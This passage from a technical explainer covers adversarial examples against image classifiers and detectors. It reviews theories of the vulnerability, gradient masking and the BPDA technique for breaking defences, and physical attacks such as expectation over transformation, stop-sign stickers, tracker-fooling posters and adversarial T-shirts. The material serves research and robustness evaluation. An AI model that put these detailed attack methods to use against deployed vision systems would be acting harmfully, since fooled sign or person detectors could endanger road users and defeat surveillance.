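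This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation. It is harder to reconcile with the results from MALT, although MALT measured only the gradient's length, while Sotoudeh and Thakur compared whole gradients. FGSM can still work when the slope varies a great deal, as long as the loss rises more than it falls along FGSM's path. Where it doesn't, as with the two-pixel classifier, PGD can still succeed.

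Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This fits poorly with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The formula $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ suggests that the vulnerability comes from steep slopes instead, since a linear function with small weights is hard to attack.

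### The role of input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the effect of the number of input values, $d$, on vulnerability depends on how the weights are set. Each input value adds another $\varepsilon|w_i|$ to the sum in the linear argument, so the sum would grow in proportion to $d$ if the typical weight stayed the same size. But engineers start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. The sum then grows as $d\times1/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$.

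Suppose the picture in the worked example doubles in width and height, to 40,000 values. The weights shrink from 0.01 to 0.005. The gradient step now changes the score by 0.01 × 40,000 × 0.005 = 2.0, while the typical random change is still 0.01.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the $\sqrt d$ growth for untrained networks of almost any architecture, though the proof leaves out residual networks, a common design with shortcuts between layers. To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. This added no information, and accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same, but gradients still grew as $\sqrt d$ and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

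Other theories attribute the vulnerability to the data, based on proofs that robust classification gets harder in high dimensions if the data spread evenly across all of them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs don't do this, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. Their experiment supports the objection, since the copied pixels made the networks more vulnerable without making the task harder. Higher resolution doesn't have to be a handicap either, since adversarial training on real high-resolution photographs gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than after shrinking the images.

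Recent proofs that adversarial examples exist include *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Results for random networks show that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything, but they don't explain why a trained network has steep slopes in particular directions.

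### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that those directions carry real information. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

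$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. It might be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such a texture as readily as ears or a tail. An attacker can then erase the texture or replace it with that of another class without a person noticing.

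In their main experiment, they perturb each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigns it a different, chosen class, and then store it with that class as its label. For example, they alter a picture of a dog until the network labels it a cat, and store it as "cat". To a person, nearly every label in the resulting training set looks wrong. They then train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should learn nothing useful from them.

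| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because when every dog is labelled "cat", the visible features of a dog predict "cat" throughout training. A network that relied on those features would get the real test photographs wrong.

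In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. So changing only the training data can make a network more robust.

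Gabriel Goh, one of several researchers who objected, suggested that the perturbations leak some robust features of the new class into the image. He found that this could account for a little of the accuracy when the new class is random. The objection is weaker when the old class determines the new one, because the robust features then mostly point to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that the formal definition includes contrived features, made by combining a robust feature with a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network trained on such features would have failed on the test photographs.

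Preetum Nakkiran challenged the theory by constructing adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them learned nothing that generalised. Ilyas and colleagues therefore acknowledge that non-robust features are only one source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the rest "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features, which experimenters extract from supervised models, are useful features at all.

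### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work examines superposition, which happens when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. For example, if three concepts' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, a push of 1.0 along one also lowers the reading for each of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference by adding up many small side effects.

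Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause of this vulnerability. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only the second effect, so it remains unclear whether superposition causes the vulnerability of full-sized networks or merely changes along with it.

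*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the sets of inputs that a network treats as one concept. It also reviews an older idea, that networks are reliable on natural-looking images and brittle everywhere else. The older idea can't be the whole explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples among natural-looking images.

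Gorton and Lewis say the field has no consensus on the mechanism. Some of the proposed explanations are compatible. Non-robust features could explain why the slopes are steep in certain directions, and the linear argument would then explain how small changes along those directions add up. An attacker can use an informative gradient without knowing which explanation is right.

### When the gradient is useless

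Some models are easy to fool even though their gradients don help an attacker find a perturbation. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Their designers had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself.

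Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some step in the defence is not differentiable. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. Because most small changes leave the row unchanged, the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Another defence made gradients stochastic by resizing each picture by a random amount and adding a border of random width before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size works poorly for the next, but an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

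Very long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for instance, used a generative model to clean each image step by step before classification. Its designers thought an attack through the whole system was impractical because the gradient would vanish.

To deal with shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues developed a substitute called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the troublesome step and $f$ the classifier after it. Many defences clean up the image without changing it much, so $g(x)\approx x$ and the slope of $g$ is roughly 1. The attacker can then use

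$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

With BPDA, the attacker sends the image forward through the real defence but computes the gradient backward as though $g$ left the image unchanged. Suppose $g$ rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth and the classifier's score is three times the result. At 0.52 the true slope is zero. The forward pass rounds this to 0.5, and the backward pass returns the classifier's slope of 3, so the attacker raises the pixel by 0.04. The real defence then rounds 0.56 to 0.6, and the score rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

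For a step that changes the image more drastically, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles the step, but only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass too, the attack was much weaker or failed completely. Because the gradient is only approximate, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

For long cleaning procedures, they also proposed searching over a new variable $z$, where $x=h(z)$ and $h$ is chosen so that the cleaning step does not change $h(z)$. The attacker can then differentiate through $h$ instead of through the cleaning step.

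| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean fragments, and similar transformations | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The defences were tested on different datasets and with different perturbation budgets, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial images that the generator could produce, which even a perfect version of the defence would have let through. Their attack on the imperfect version succeeded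 45 per cent of the time.

Obfuscation can also weaken a defence that works. With adversarial training alone, accuracy was about 50 per cent at ε = 0.031, and the new attacks did not undermine its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding appeared to raise accuracy to 80 per cent, but BPDA reduced it to 30 per cent. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined network was trained against a weak attack and so did not learn to resist a stronger one.

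### How to tell a failed attack from a robust model

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that the attack is at fault:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Success stays below 100 per cent even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget brings hardly any more successes.

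With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attack should be able to fool any classifier. FGSM fails on the two-pixel classifier at every ε, which indicates that the method can't find adversarial examples that should exist, rather than that the classifier is robust.

The second sign appeared in the original tests of thermometer encoding, where perturbations computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 per cent. The gap was much smaller in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), where accuracy was 13.22 per cent under a black-box FGSM attack and 14.04 per cent under the white-box version. The white-box attack failed on images where the loss was close to zero.

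*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned such signs into a checklist. It recommends that evaluators plot attack success against budget, extend the plot until success reaches 100 per cent, and compare attacks image by image, because averages can mislead. If two attacks fool a model on opposite halves of the images, each leaves accuracy at 50 per cent, but together they reduce it to zero. The checklist also includes an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs after learning how the defence works. Pintor (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of the evaluation with six indicators that detect failures during the optimisation, and tested them on more than 15 models.

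### Does gradient failure still mislead evaluations?

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen further defences after the 2018 study, with the same outcome. A more recent defence, which combines a network's internal representations at several noisy resolutions, had held up against several state-of-the-art attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) traced much of its apparent strength to masking caused by the noise and the averaging. Standard adaptive techniques cut its accuracy from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes.

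Gradient masking can also occur in networks without an added defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marks on ballots and found gradients of exactly zero in two of them. The cause was the same rounding to zero that Croce and Hein found on CIFAR-10. On a third network, APGD's success did not rise steadily with the budget, which is one of the warning signs of masking. A modified DLR loss fixed the problem.

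*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For one compression model, replacing the gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack, so the gradient carried almost no information. Making the reconstructions more realistic did appear to give genuine robustness.

Evaluators now commonly run checks, though not always the same ones. A 2025 review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, describes testing with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, as an unwritten rule for new defences. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checked its defence for all five warning signs and reported that it passed. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, relied mainly on showing that white-box attacks beat transferred ones, and left the full AutoAttack suite to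 future work.

*DRIFT* (2025) tested the gradient itself, by comparing the slope it predicts in a random direction $v$ with a slope measured from two nearby points:

$$v\cdot\nabla_xJ(x,y)\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{J(x+\eta v,y)-J(x-\eta v,y)}{2\eta}.$$

The two agreed closely, which is good evidence against a broken gradient. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because an attack that follows the gradient can fail even when the gradient is correct at every point, as FGSM does on the two-pixel classifier. Athalye and colleagues also caution that their warning signs may not catch every case of masking.

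Evaluations can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues did so because a bug had made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. They corrected the figures in a later version.

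## How is a perturbation made to survive changes of viewpoint and light?

A camera in a moving car photographs the same stop sign many times, and the sign's size, slant and brightness change between pictures. FGSM, PGD and the minimum-norm attacks compute a perturbation for one fixed picture. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a perturbation could keep working while the camera moved, and the dispute led to a method that many later physical attacks used.

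### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested three standard attacks on stop signs, including FGSM and an iterative version of it, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They cropped the signs out of photographs taken from a car, perturbed them, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. To give the attacks a good chance, they allowed FGSM to change each pixel value by 51 levels out of 255. Their main target was YOLO, a widely used object detector.

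At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65 per cent of the unperturbed prints and 29 per cent of the prints with the iterative perturbation. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28 and 27 per cent, so the perturbation had lost nearly all its effect. Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, running YOLO on two frames a second. In one drive, YOLO mistook a perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded that a perturbation works only from a narrow range of distances, so a car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would still recognise the sign.

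The evidence had weaknesses. YOLO missed most of the unperturbed prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room for a perturbation to reduce detection further. The attack was also designed to push all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including the coordinates of its boxes, which Lu and colleagues acknowledged was wasted effort. Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack, either. With FGSM perturbations computed on a separate classifier of traffic signs, YOLO detected 47 per cent of the prints at 0.5 metres and only 7 per cent at 1.5 metres, compared with 67 and 30 per cent of the unperturbed prints, probably because these perturbations had a coarser pattern.

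Other researchers quickly objected. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow, who wrote much of the early work on adversarial examples, said the perturbations had clearly interfered with the detector. His frequent collaborator Nicolas Papernot expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several angles at once.

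In *Robust adversarial inputs*, published by OpenAI on 17 July, Athalye (2017) began by confirming that ordinary perturbations are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2 per cent restored the label "tabby cat". He then computed a perturbation that worked at every size in a chosen range.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) compared three ways of making the cat look like an oil filter at magnifications from 1 to 5. PGD on the original picture worked only at a magnification of 1. PGD on five copies, magnified 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times, worked at those five sizes but failed in between. Sampling new random magnifications from the whole range at every step worked throughout the range. They also printed their images, moved a phone camera around them and reported that the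 perturbations still worked, but gave no success rate.

Lu's group used a moving camera to test existing attacks on a detector, while Athalye and Sutskever used a picture of a cat to test a new attack on a classifier. The new attack's success refuted the idea that a moving camera protects models in general, but it did not show whether anyone could build a road sign that a detector would keep missing.

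### Expectation over transformation

The new method is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and looks for an image $x'$ that does well on average over all of them:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

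Here $y_t$ is the target class and $t(x')$ is the transformed image that the model receives. The first version of the method limited the ℓ∞ size of the change to the original file. The 2018 version of the paper, by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, instead limits the expected distance $d$ between the transformed images with and without the perturbation. This is a better measure of visibility for a solid object, because it compares the views an observer would have rather than the flat file that holds the object's colours.

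The distance is Euclidean, but in LAB colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness and two colour axes. Equal distances in LAB correspond roughly to equal differences for a human viewer, which isn't true of red, green and blue values. In practice the attacker turns the limit into a penalty with weight λ:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

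Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, since $T$ usually contains infinitely many transformations. But the distribution doesn't depend on $x'$, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a handful of samples gives an estimate. For the first term,

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_{x'}\log P(y_t\mid t_i(x')).$$

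At each iteration, the attacker draws $n$ transformations, applies each to the current image, runs a backward pass through the model and the transformation, and updates the image using the average of the gradients. The sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and the computation grows in proportion to $n$, so halving the error takes four times as much computation. Drawing new transformations at each step keeps the search from fitting one set of views, as it did with the five fixed magnifications.

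### From the camera image back to the texture

For a flat picture, $t$ might be a rotation followed by a change of brightness, both easy to differentiate. For a solid object, the attacker controls a texture, which is the flat image wrapped around the surface, but the model receives a picture of the object from one side. The attacker therefore has to backpropagate the gradient from that picture to the texture.

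The 2018 paper makes this simple by fixing the pose, background and light in each sample. The rendered picture is then a linear function of the texture:

$$t(x)=Mx+b.$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ gives the weights of the texture cells that contribute to the colour of one pixel in the rendered picture. The vector $b$ contains the background and any light that adds a constant. Changing the pose or lighting changes $M$ and $b$, but within one sample neither depends on the texture.

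Suppose that three-quarters of a pixel shows one texture cell, a quarter shows its neighbour, and dim light halves the brightness. The two cells then have weights of 0.375 and 0.125 in that pixel. If the loss rises by 8 per unit of brightness at that pixel, it rises by 3 per unit of the first cell and by 1 per unit of the second. Doing this for every pixel and adding up the results for each cell is the same as multiplying the picture's gradient by the transpose of $M$, which takes little computation because most of the weights are zero. A cell on the far side of the object has no weight in any pixel of this view, so it gets a gradient only from samples that show it.

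The 2D tests varied size from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original and rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, along with position, brightness and noise. The simulated 3D tests allowed any rotation. For the two objects they 3D-printed, Athalye's group also varied brightness from half to double and shifted each colour channel separately, to cover unknown lighting and errors in the printed colours.

| Test | Share of views that the classifier gave the target label |
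|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 96.4% on average |
| 200 solid objects, simulated | 83.4% on average |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photographs | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photographs | 59% |

When the attack on a printed object didn't produce the target label, the classifier usually still made an error, often choosing a related label. It labelled the turtle a revolver or a holster in some pictures, and the baseball a coffee or a bakery. An untargeted score would therefore be higher than 82 and 59 per cent. The photographer walked around the objects and moved them about, so the photographs aren't a random sample from any defined set of conditions. With only two objects, the gap between 82 and 59 per cent is also little help in predicting how a third would do.

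### Why a wider range needs a larger perturbation

The 2018 paper reports that robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than robustness to rotation, translation and rescaling together, and that solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat images. Part of the reason is that a perturbation that works in every condition in a wide range also works in any narrower range inside it, so the smallest perturbation for the wide range can't be smaller than the smallest one for the narrow range.

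It is usually larger because different views call for different changes. Take a texture with four cells and two views, and suppose that the target's score changes with each cell at the following rates:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| From the side | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An attacker who cares only about the front view can change every cell by ε in the right direction, which raises the score by $(2+1+1+2)\varepsilon=6\varepsilon$. An attacker who follows the average gradient changes only cells 1 and 3, because the two views' gradients cancel in the other cells, and raises the score by 3ε in each view. No perturbation within the same budget raises both scores further. The attacker would have to double the budget to gain 6ε in both views.

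This disagreement affects fine patterns most. If a camera moves slightly closer, a pattern of single-pixel dots lands on different pixels, where its changes push the model's output in the wrong direction, while a broad patch of colour still mostly overlaps its old position.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) also found that a larger perturbation worked better on new video, in this case against a face detector. A small perturbation hid a face in all 60 video frames used to compute it, but the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 frames from a new video. With a large perturbation, it found the face in only 1 of the 20. They also tested whether perturbations survived halving a picture's resolution and enlarging it again. This undid the effect in all ten cases where the perturbation was made for a single picture, but for one stop sign with a perturbation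 made for many views, it raised detection only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames.

EOT cannot make a perturbation survive every transformation, however large the perturbation budget. For example, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with random noise. A less extreme example is a flat sign viewed edge-on, where the perturbation barely appears in the image.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

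EOT draws all its conditions from formulas. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worried that formulas would miss some physical effects, so they also used real photographs. Their Robust Physical Perturbations algorithm (RP2) solves

$$\min_\delta\;\lambda\|\alpha\odot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(x_i+T_i(\alpha\odot\delta),\,y^*\big),$$

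where $y^*$ is the target class and $J$ is the loss for that class. The images $x_i$ include photographs of real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as versions with artificial changes of crop, brightness and shape. $T_i$ applies the sign's pose in image $i$ to the perturbation, so that when the sign is turned, the perturbation turns with it. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

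The mask α confines the perturbation to part of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues found that the mask's position affects the attack, and they chose the position in two stages. They first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to concentrate the changes in a few sensitive regions. They then placed a mask shaped like graffiti or abstract art on those regions and optimised again with an ℓ2 penalty. The perturbation is visible, but a passer-by might take it for vandalism.

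They tested the signs from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away, and from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour. They used two classifiers, one trained to recognize American signs and the other German signs plus American stop signs. Each attack was meant to make the classifier label the sign as a particular speed-limit sign.

| Perturbation of a stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success in video from the car |
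|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Athalye's group had two objections to using real photographs. An attacker has to take and prepare many of them for each perturbation, and the approach doesn't extend easily to solid objects, where no simple mapping connects the texture to the camera image. Eykholt and colleagues replied, in effect, that their perturbations worked on existing, full-sized objects, whereas Athalye's turtle was a small replica.

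### Do the signs fool a detector?

In both their tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign from the picture by hand before passing it to the classifier. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original pictures and videos. Both detected the perturbed signs about as well as ordinary ones.

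They blamed the cropping. A tight crop resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the classifier receives nearly the same picture every time. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are never quite centred, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage at shifting positions. A later test by Eykholt and colleagues partly supports this explanation. With random crops that still contained most of the sign, targeted success of the abstract stickers fell from 100 to 70 per cent on one classifier and from 80 to 60 per cent on the other. The classifiers were still wrong on at least 90 per cent of the random crops.

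By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had made a physical pattern that could fool a detector, two months after Lu's group wrote that there was no evidence this was possible. They marked the corners of stop signs in video frames and mapped one shared pattern onto every sign. They then adjusted the pattern to minimise the highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave any box in a frame, averaged over all frames. They printed three patterns. The two milder ones fooled the detector only occasionally, but the most extreme one worked much better. With trees behind it, the detector found a bright version of that sign in 1 of 35 frames and a darker version in 12 of 42. It found ordinary signs in 71 of 77 frames, even though they were smaller. The bright version worked far less well against the sky, where the detector found it in 22 of 24 close-range frames.

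*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP2 to detectors, both to hide stop signs and to make a detector report stop signs that weren't there. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with changes it described as overt, large enough for a person to notice. These signs don't fit the description in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), which calls adversarial perturbations imperceptible to human eyes.

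Lu and colleagues were right about the attacks that existed in July 2017 but too optimistic about later ones, which achieved their range by making more visible changes. That visibility makes the practical threat harder to judge. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that someone willing to alter a sign conspicuously could put a bag over it or knock it down, with much less expertise. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs even when nobody is attacking them.

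### Average case or worst case?

The graffiti stickers succeeded in 10 of 15 positions, or 66.7 per cent, but that average can mislead because all five failures were at close range. Eykholt and colleagues recorded seven successes in seven positions from 15 feet or more, and three in eight from 5 and 10 feet. The failures up close may not protect a car much, since a driver or computer that first reads the sign correctly at 10 feet has little room left to brake. The danger would have been quite different if the five failures had been at long range, even though the average would have been the same.

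Optimising an average can also favour a perturbation that fails in some conditions. Suppose one perturbation gives the target class a probability of 0.9 in nine conditions and 0.01 in the tenth, for an average log-probability of −0.56. Another gives 0.55 in all ten, for an average of −0.60. EOT scores the first higher, although it fails in the tenth condition and the second succeeds in all ten. The logarithm penalises very low probabilities, but not enough here to reverse the ranking.

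An attacker who needs every condition to work can optimise the worst one instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, group transformations into $K$ categories, such as rotation, lighting and translation, and give each a weight $w_i$. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1:

$$\min_\delta\max_w\;\sum_{i=1}^K w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_i}\big[F(t(x+\delta))\big]-\frac\gamma2\,\big\|w-\mathbf 1/K\big\|_2^2.$$

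$F$ is low when the attack succeeds, and $p_i$ is the distribution of transformations in category $i$. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the perturbation and one that moves weight towards the categories with higher loss. The last term pulls the weights towards equality. For example, if the loss is 0.2 for rotation and 1.0 for lighting, the best weights at γ = 2 are 0.3 and 0.7. At γ = 0.8 or below, all the weight goes to lighting. As γ grows, the objective approaches the plain average. The final weights also show which kind of transformation is hardest for the perturbation to survive.

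The quadratic term keeps the search from putting all the weight on one category, which would make it unstable. A pure worst-case objective can also fail when no perturbation works under one condition, such as the edge-on view, because the search then concentrates on that condition and neglects others where it could succeed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report average improvements of 9.39 to 35.21 per cent over ordinary PGD in digital tests on CIFAR-10. These tests cover several uses of the method, including attacks on several models at once, so they don't measure how well a perturbation survives in the physical world. By contrast, Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that minimising the maximum score for stop signs gave slightly worse results than minimising the mean. The min-max formula still averages within each category, so a perturbation could fail at every angle near 40 degrees but do well enough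 at other angles to keep the loss for rotation low.

*Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) offers two methods, one that averages the loss over several transformations and one that picks the strength of each transformation at which the attack does worst. Both are meant to make attacks transfer to other models, but the same choice arises when making a perturbation survive changes of viewpoint and light.

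### Differentiable rendering and the variables that matter

A renderer is differentiable if it can compute how the picture changes when its inputs change. The formula $Mx+b$ is a simple case in which the attacker adjusts only the texture. Gradients for an object's shape or position are harder to compute, because a pixel can switch abruptly from object to background as an edge passes over it. An attack on textures avoids that problem by sampling the pose at random and holding it fixed during each backward pass.

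Wiyatno and Xu (2019) used this approach in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* to design posters that make a tracker lose a person walking past. A tracker receives the person's position in one video frame and predicts it in the next. They modified a robotics simulator to output where each texture pixel appears in the camera image and which parts of the poster the person hides. They assumed a matte surface, a distant light like the sun and no overexposed pixels. Under these assumptions, light only multiplies each colour channel by a constant and adds another constant, so the gradient can pass back to the texture.

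Some attackers use a renderer that they can't differentiate. According to Wiyatno and Xu, the CAMOU attack dealt with this by training a second network to predict a detector's confidence from a car's texture, then following that network's gradient. They note that this takes a lot of computation and that CAMOU wasn't tested in the real world.

Sampling many conditions takes a lot of computation, so Wiyatno and Xu tested which ones an attacker needs to vary. They measured the overlap between the tracker's box and the person's true position with an ordinary poster, then subtracted the overlap with an adversarial poster. A difference of 0.2 meant that tracking faltered but recovered once the person had passed. Above 0.4, the tracker lost the person permanently. They ran each setting ten times for 1,000 iterations, sampling 20 scenes per iteration.

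| Change to the sampled scenes | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Less variety in backgrounds, people or light | Little change in strength |
| More variety in backgrounds or people | Little change in final strength |
| More variety in light | Much slower progress |
| Wider or narrower range of camera positions | Clear change; wider ranges needed more iterations |
| Person always at the centre of the poster | Faster progress and a stronger result |
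| Poster half the size | The attack failed |

Surprisingly, fixing the person's position helped. Wiyatno and Xu suggest that the same parts of the poster then received consistent gradients in every scene, so an effective pattern developed there sooner. Their results also indicate that randomising everything wastes effort. Less varied light did no harm within the modest range they simulated, but this doesn't show that an attacker could ignore lighting outdoors.

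In a real test, the posters were shown on a 50-inch television indoors, under static light, with the camera's colours corrected beforehand. When the drone camera was stationary, the tracker locked onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs, including at some distances and angles outside the sampled range. When the drone used the tracker to follow the person, the tracker locked onto the poster in only 6 of 18 runs. The drone's momentum often carried its view back to the person, and its movement caused blur and reflections that the simulation had left out.

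### Cloth

A printed T-shirt adds a difficulty that signs and turtles don't have, because it changes shape as the wearer moves. Rotating, stretching or slanting the whole pattern can't reproduce a wrinkle, which moves one part of the shirt without moving the part next to it.

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) models wrinkles with thin-plate splines, which describe how a thin metal sheet bends when someone pins it at certain points. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) recounts how the researchers collected the data. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed a person walking in it. The corners of the squares serve as anchor points that can be matched between two video frames. If $p_i$ are the anchor points in one frame, the spline predicts where any point $p$ of the shirt will be in another:

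$$g(p)=a+Ap+\sum_i c_i\,U(\|p-p_i\|),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r.$$

The vector $a$ shifts the whole pattern, and the matrix $A$ rotates, stretches and slants it. The sum adds the wrinkles, with one coefficient vector $c_i$ for each anchor. The coefficients place every anchor where the video shows it, and the spline bends less than any other smooth surface that does this. Between the anchors, the spline is therefore an estimate, and it can miss a fold smaller than a checkerboard square.

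The attacker can then include these deformations among the transformations in EOT. For a fixed deformation, each camera pixel is again a weighted mix of a few cells of the pattern, so the spline only supplies another matrix $M$, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pattern as before.

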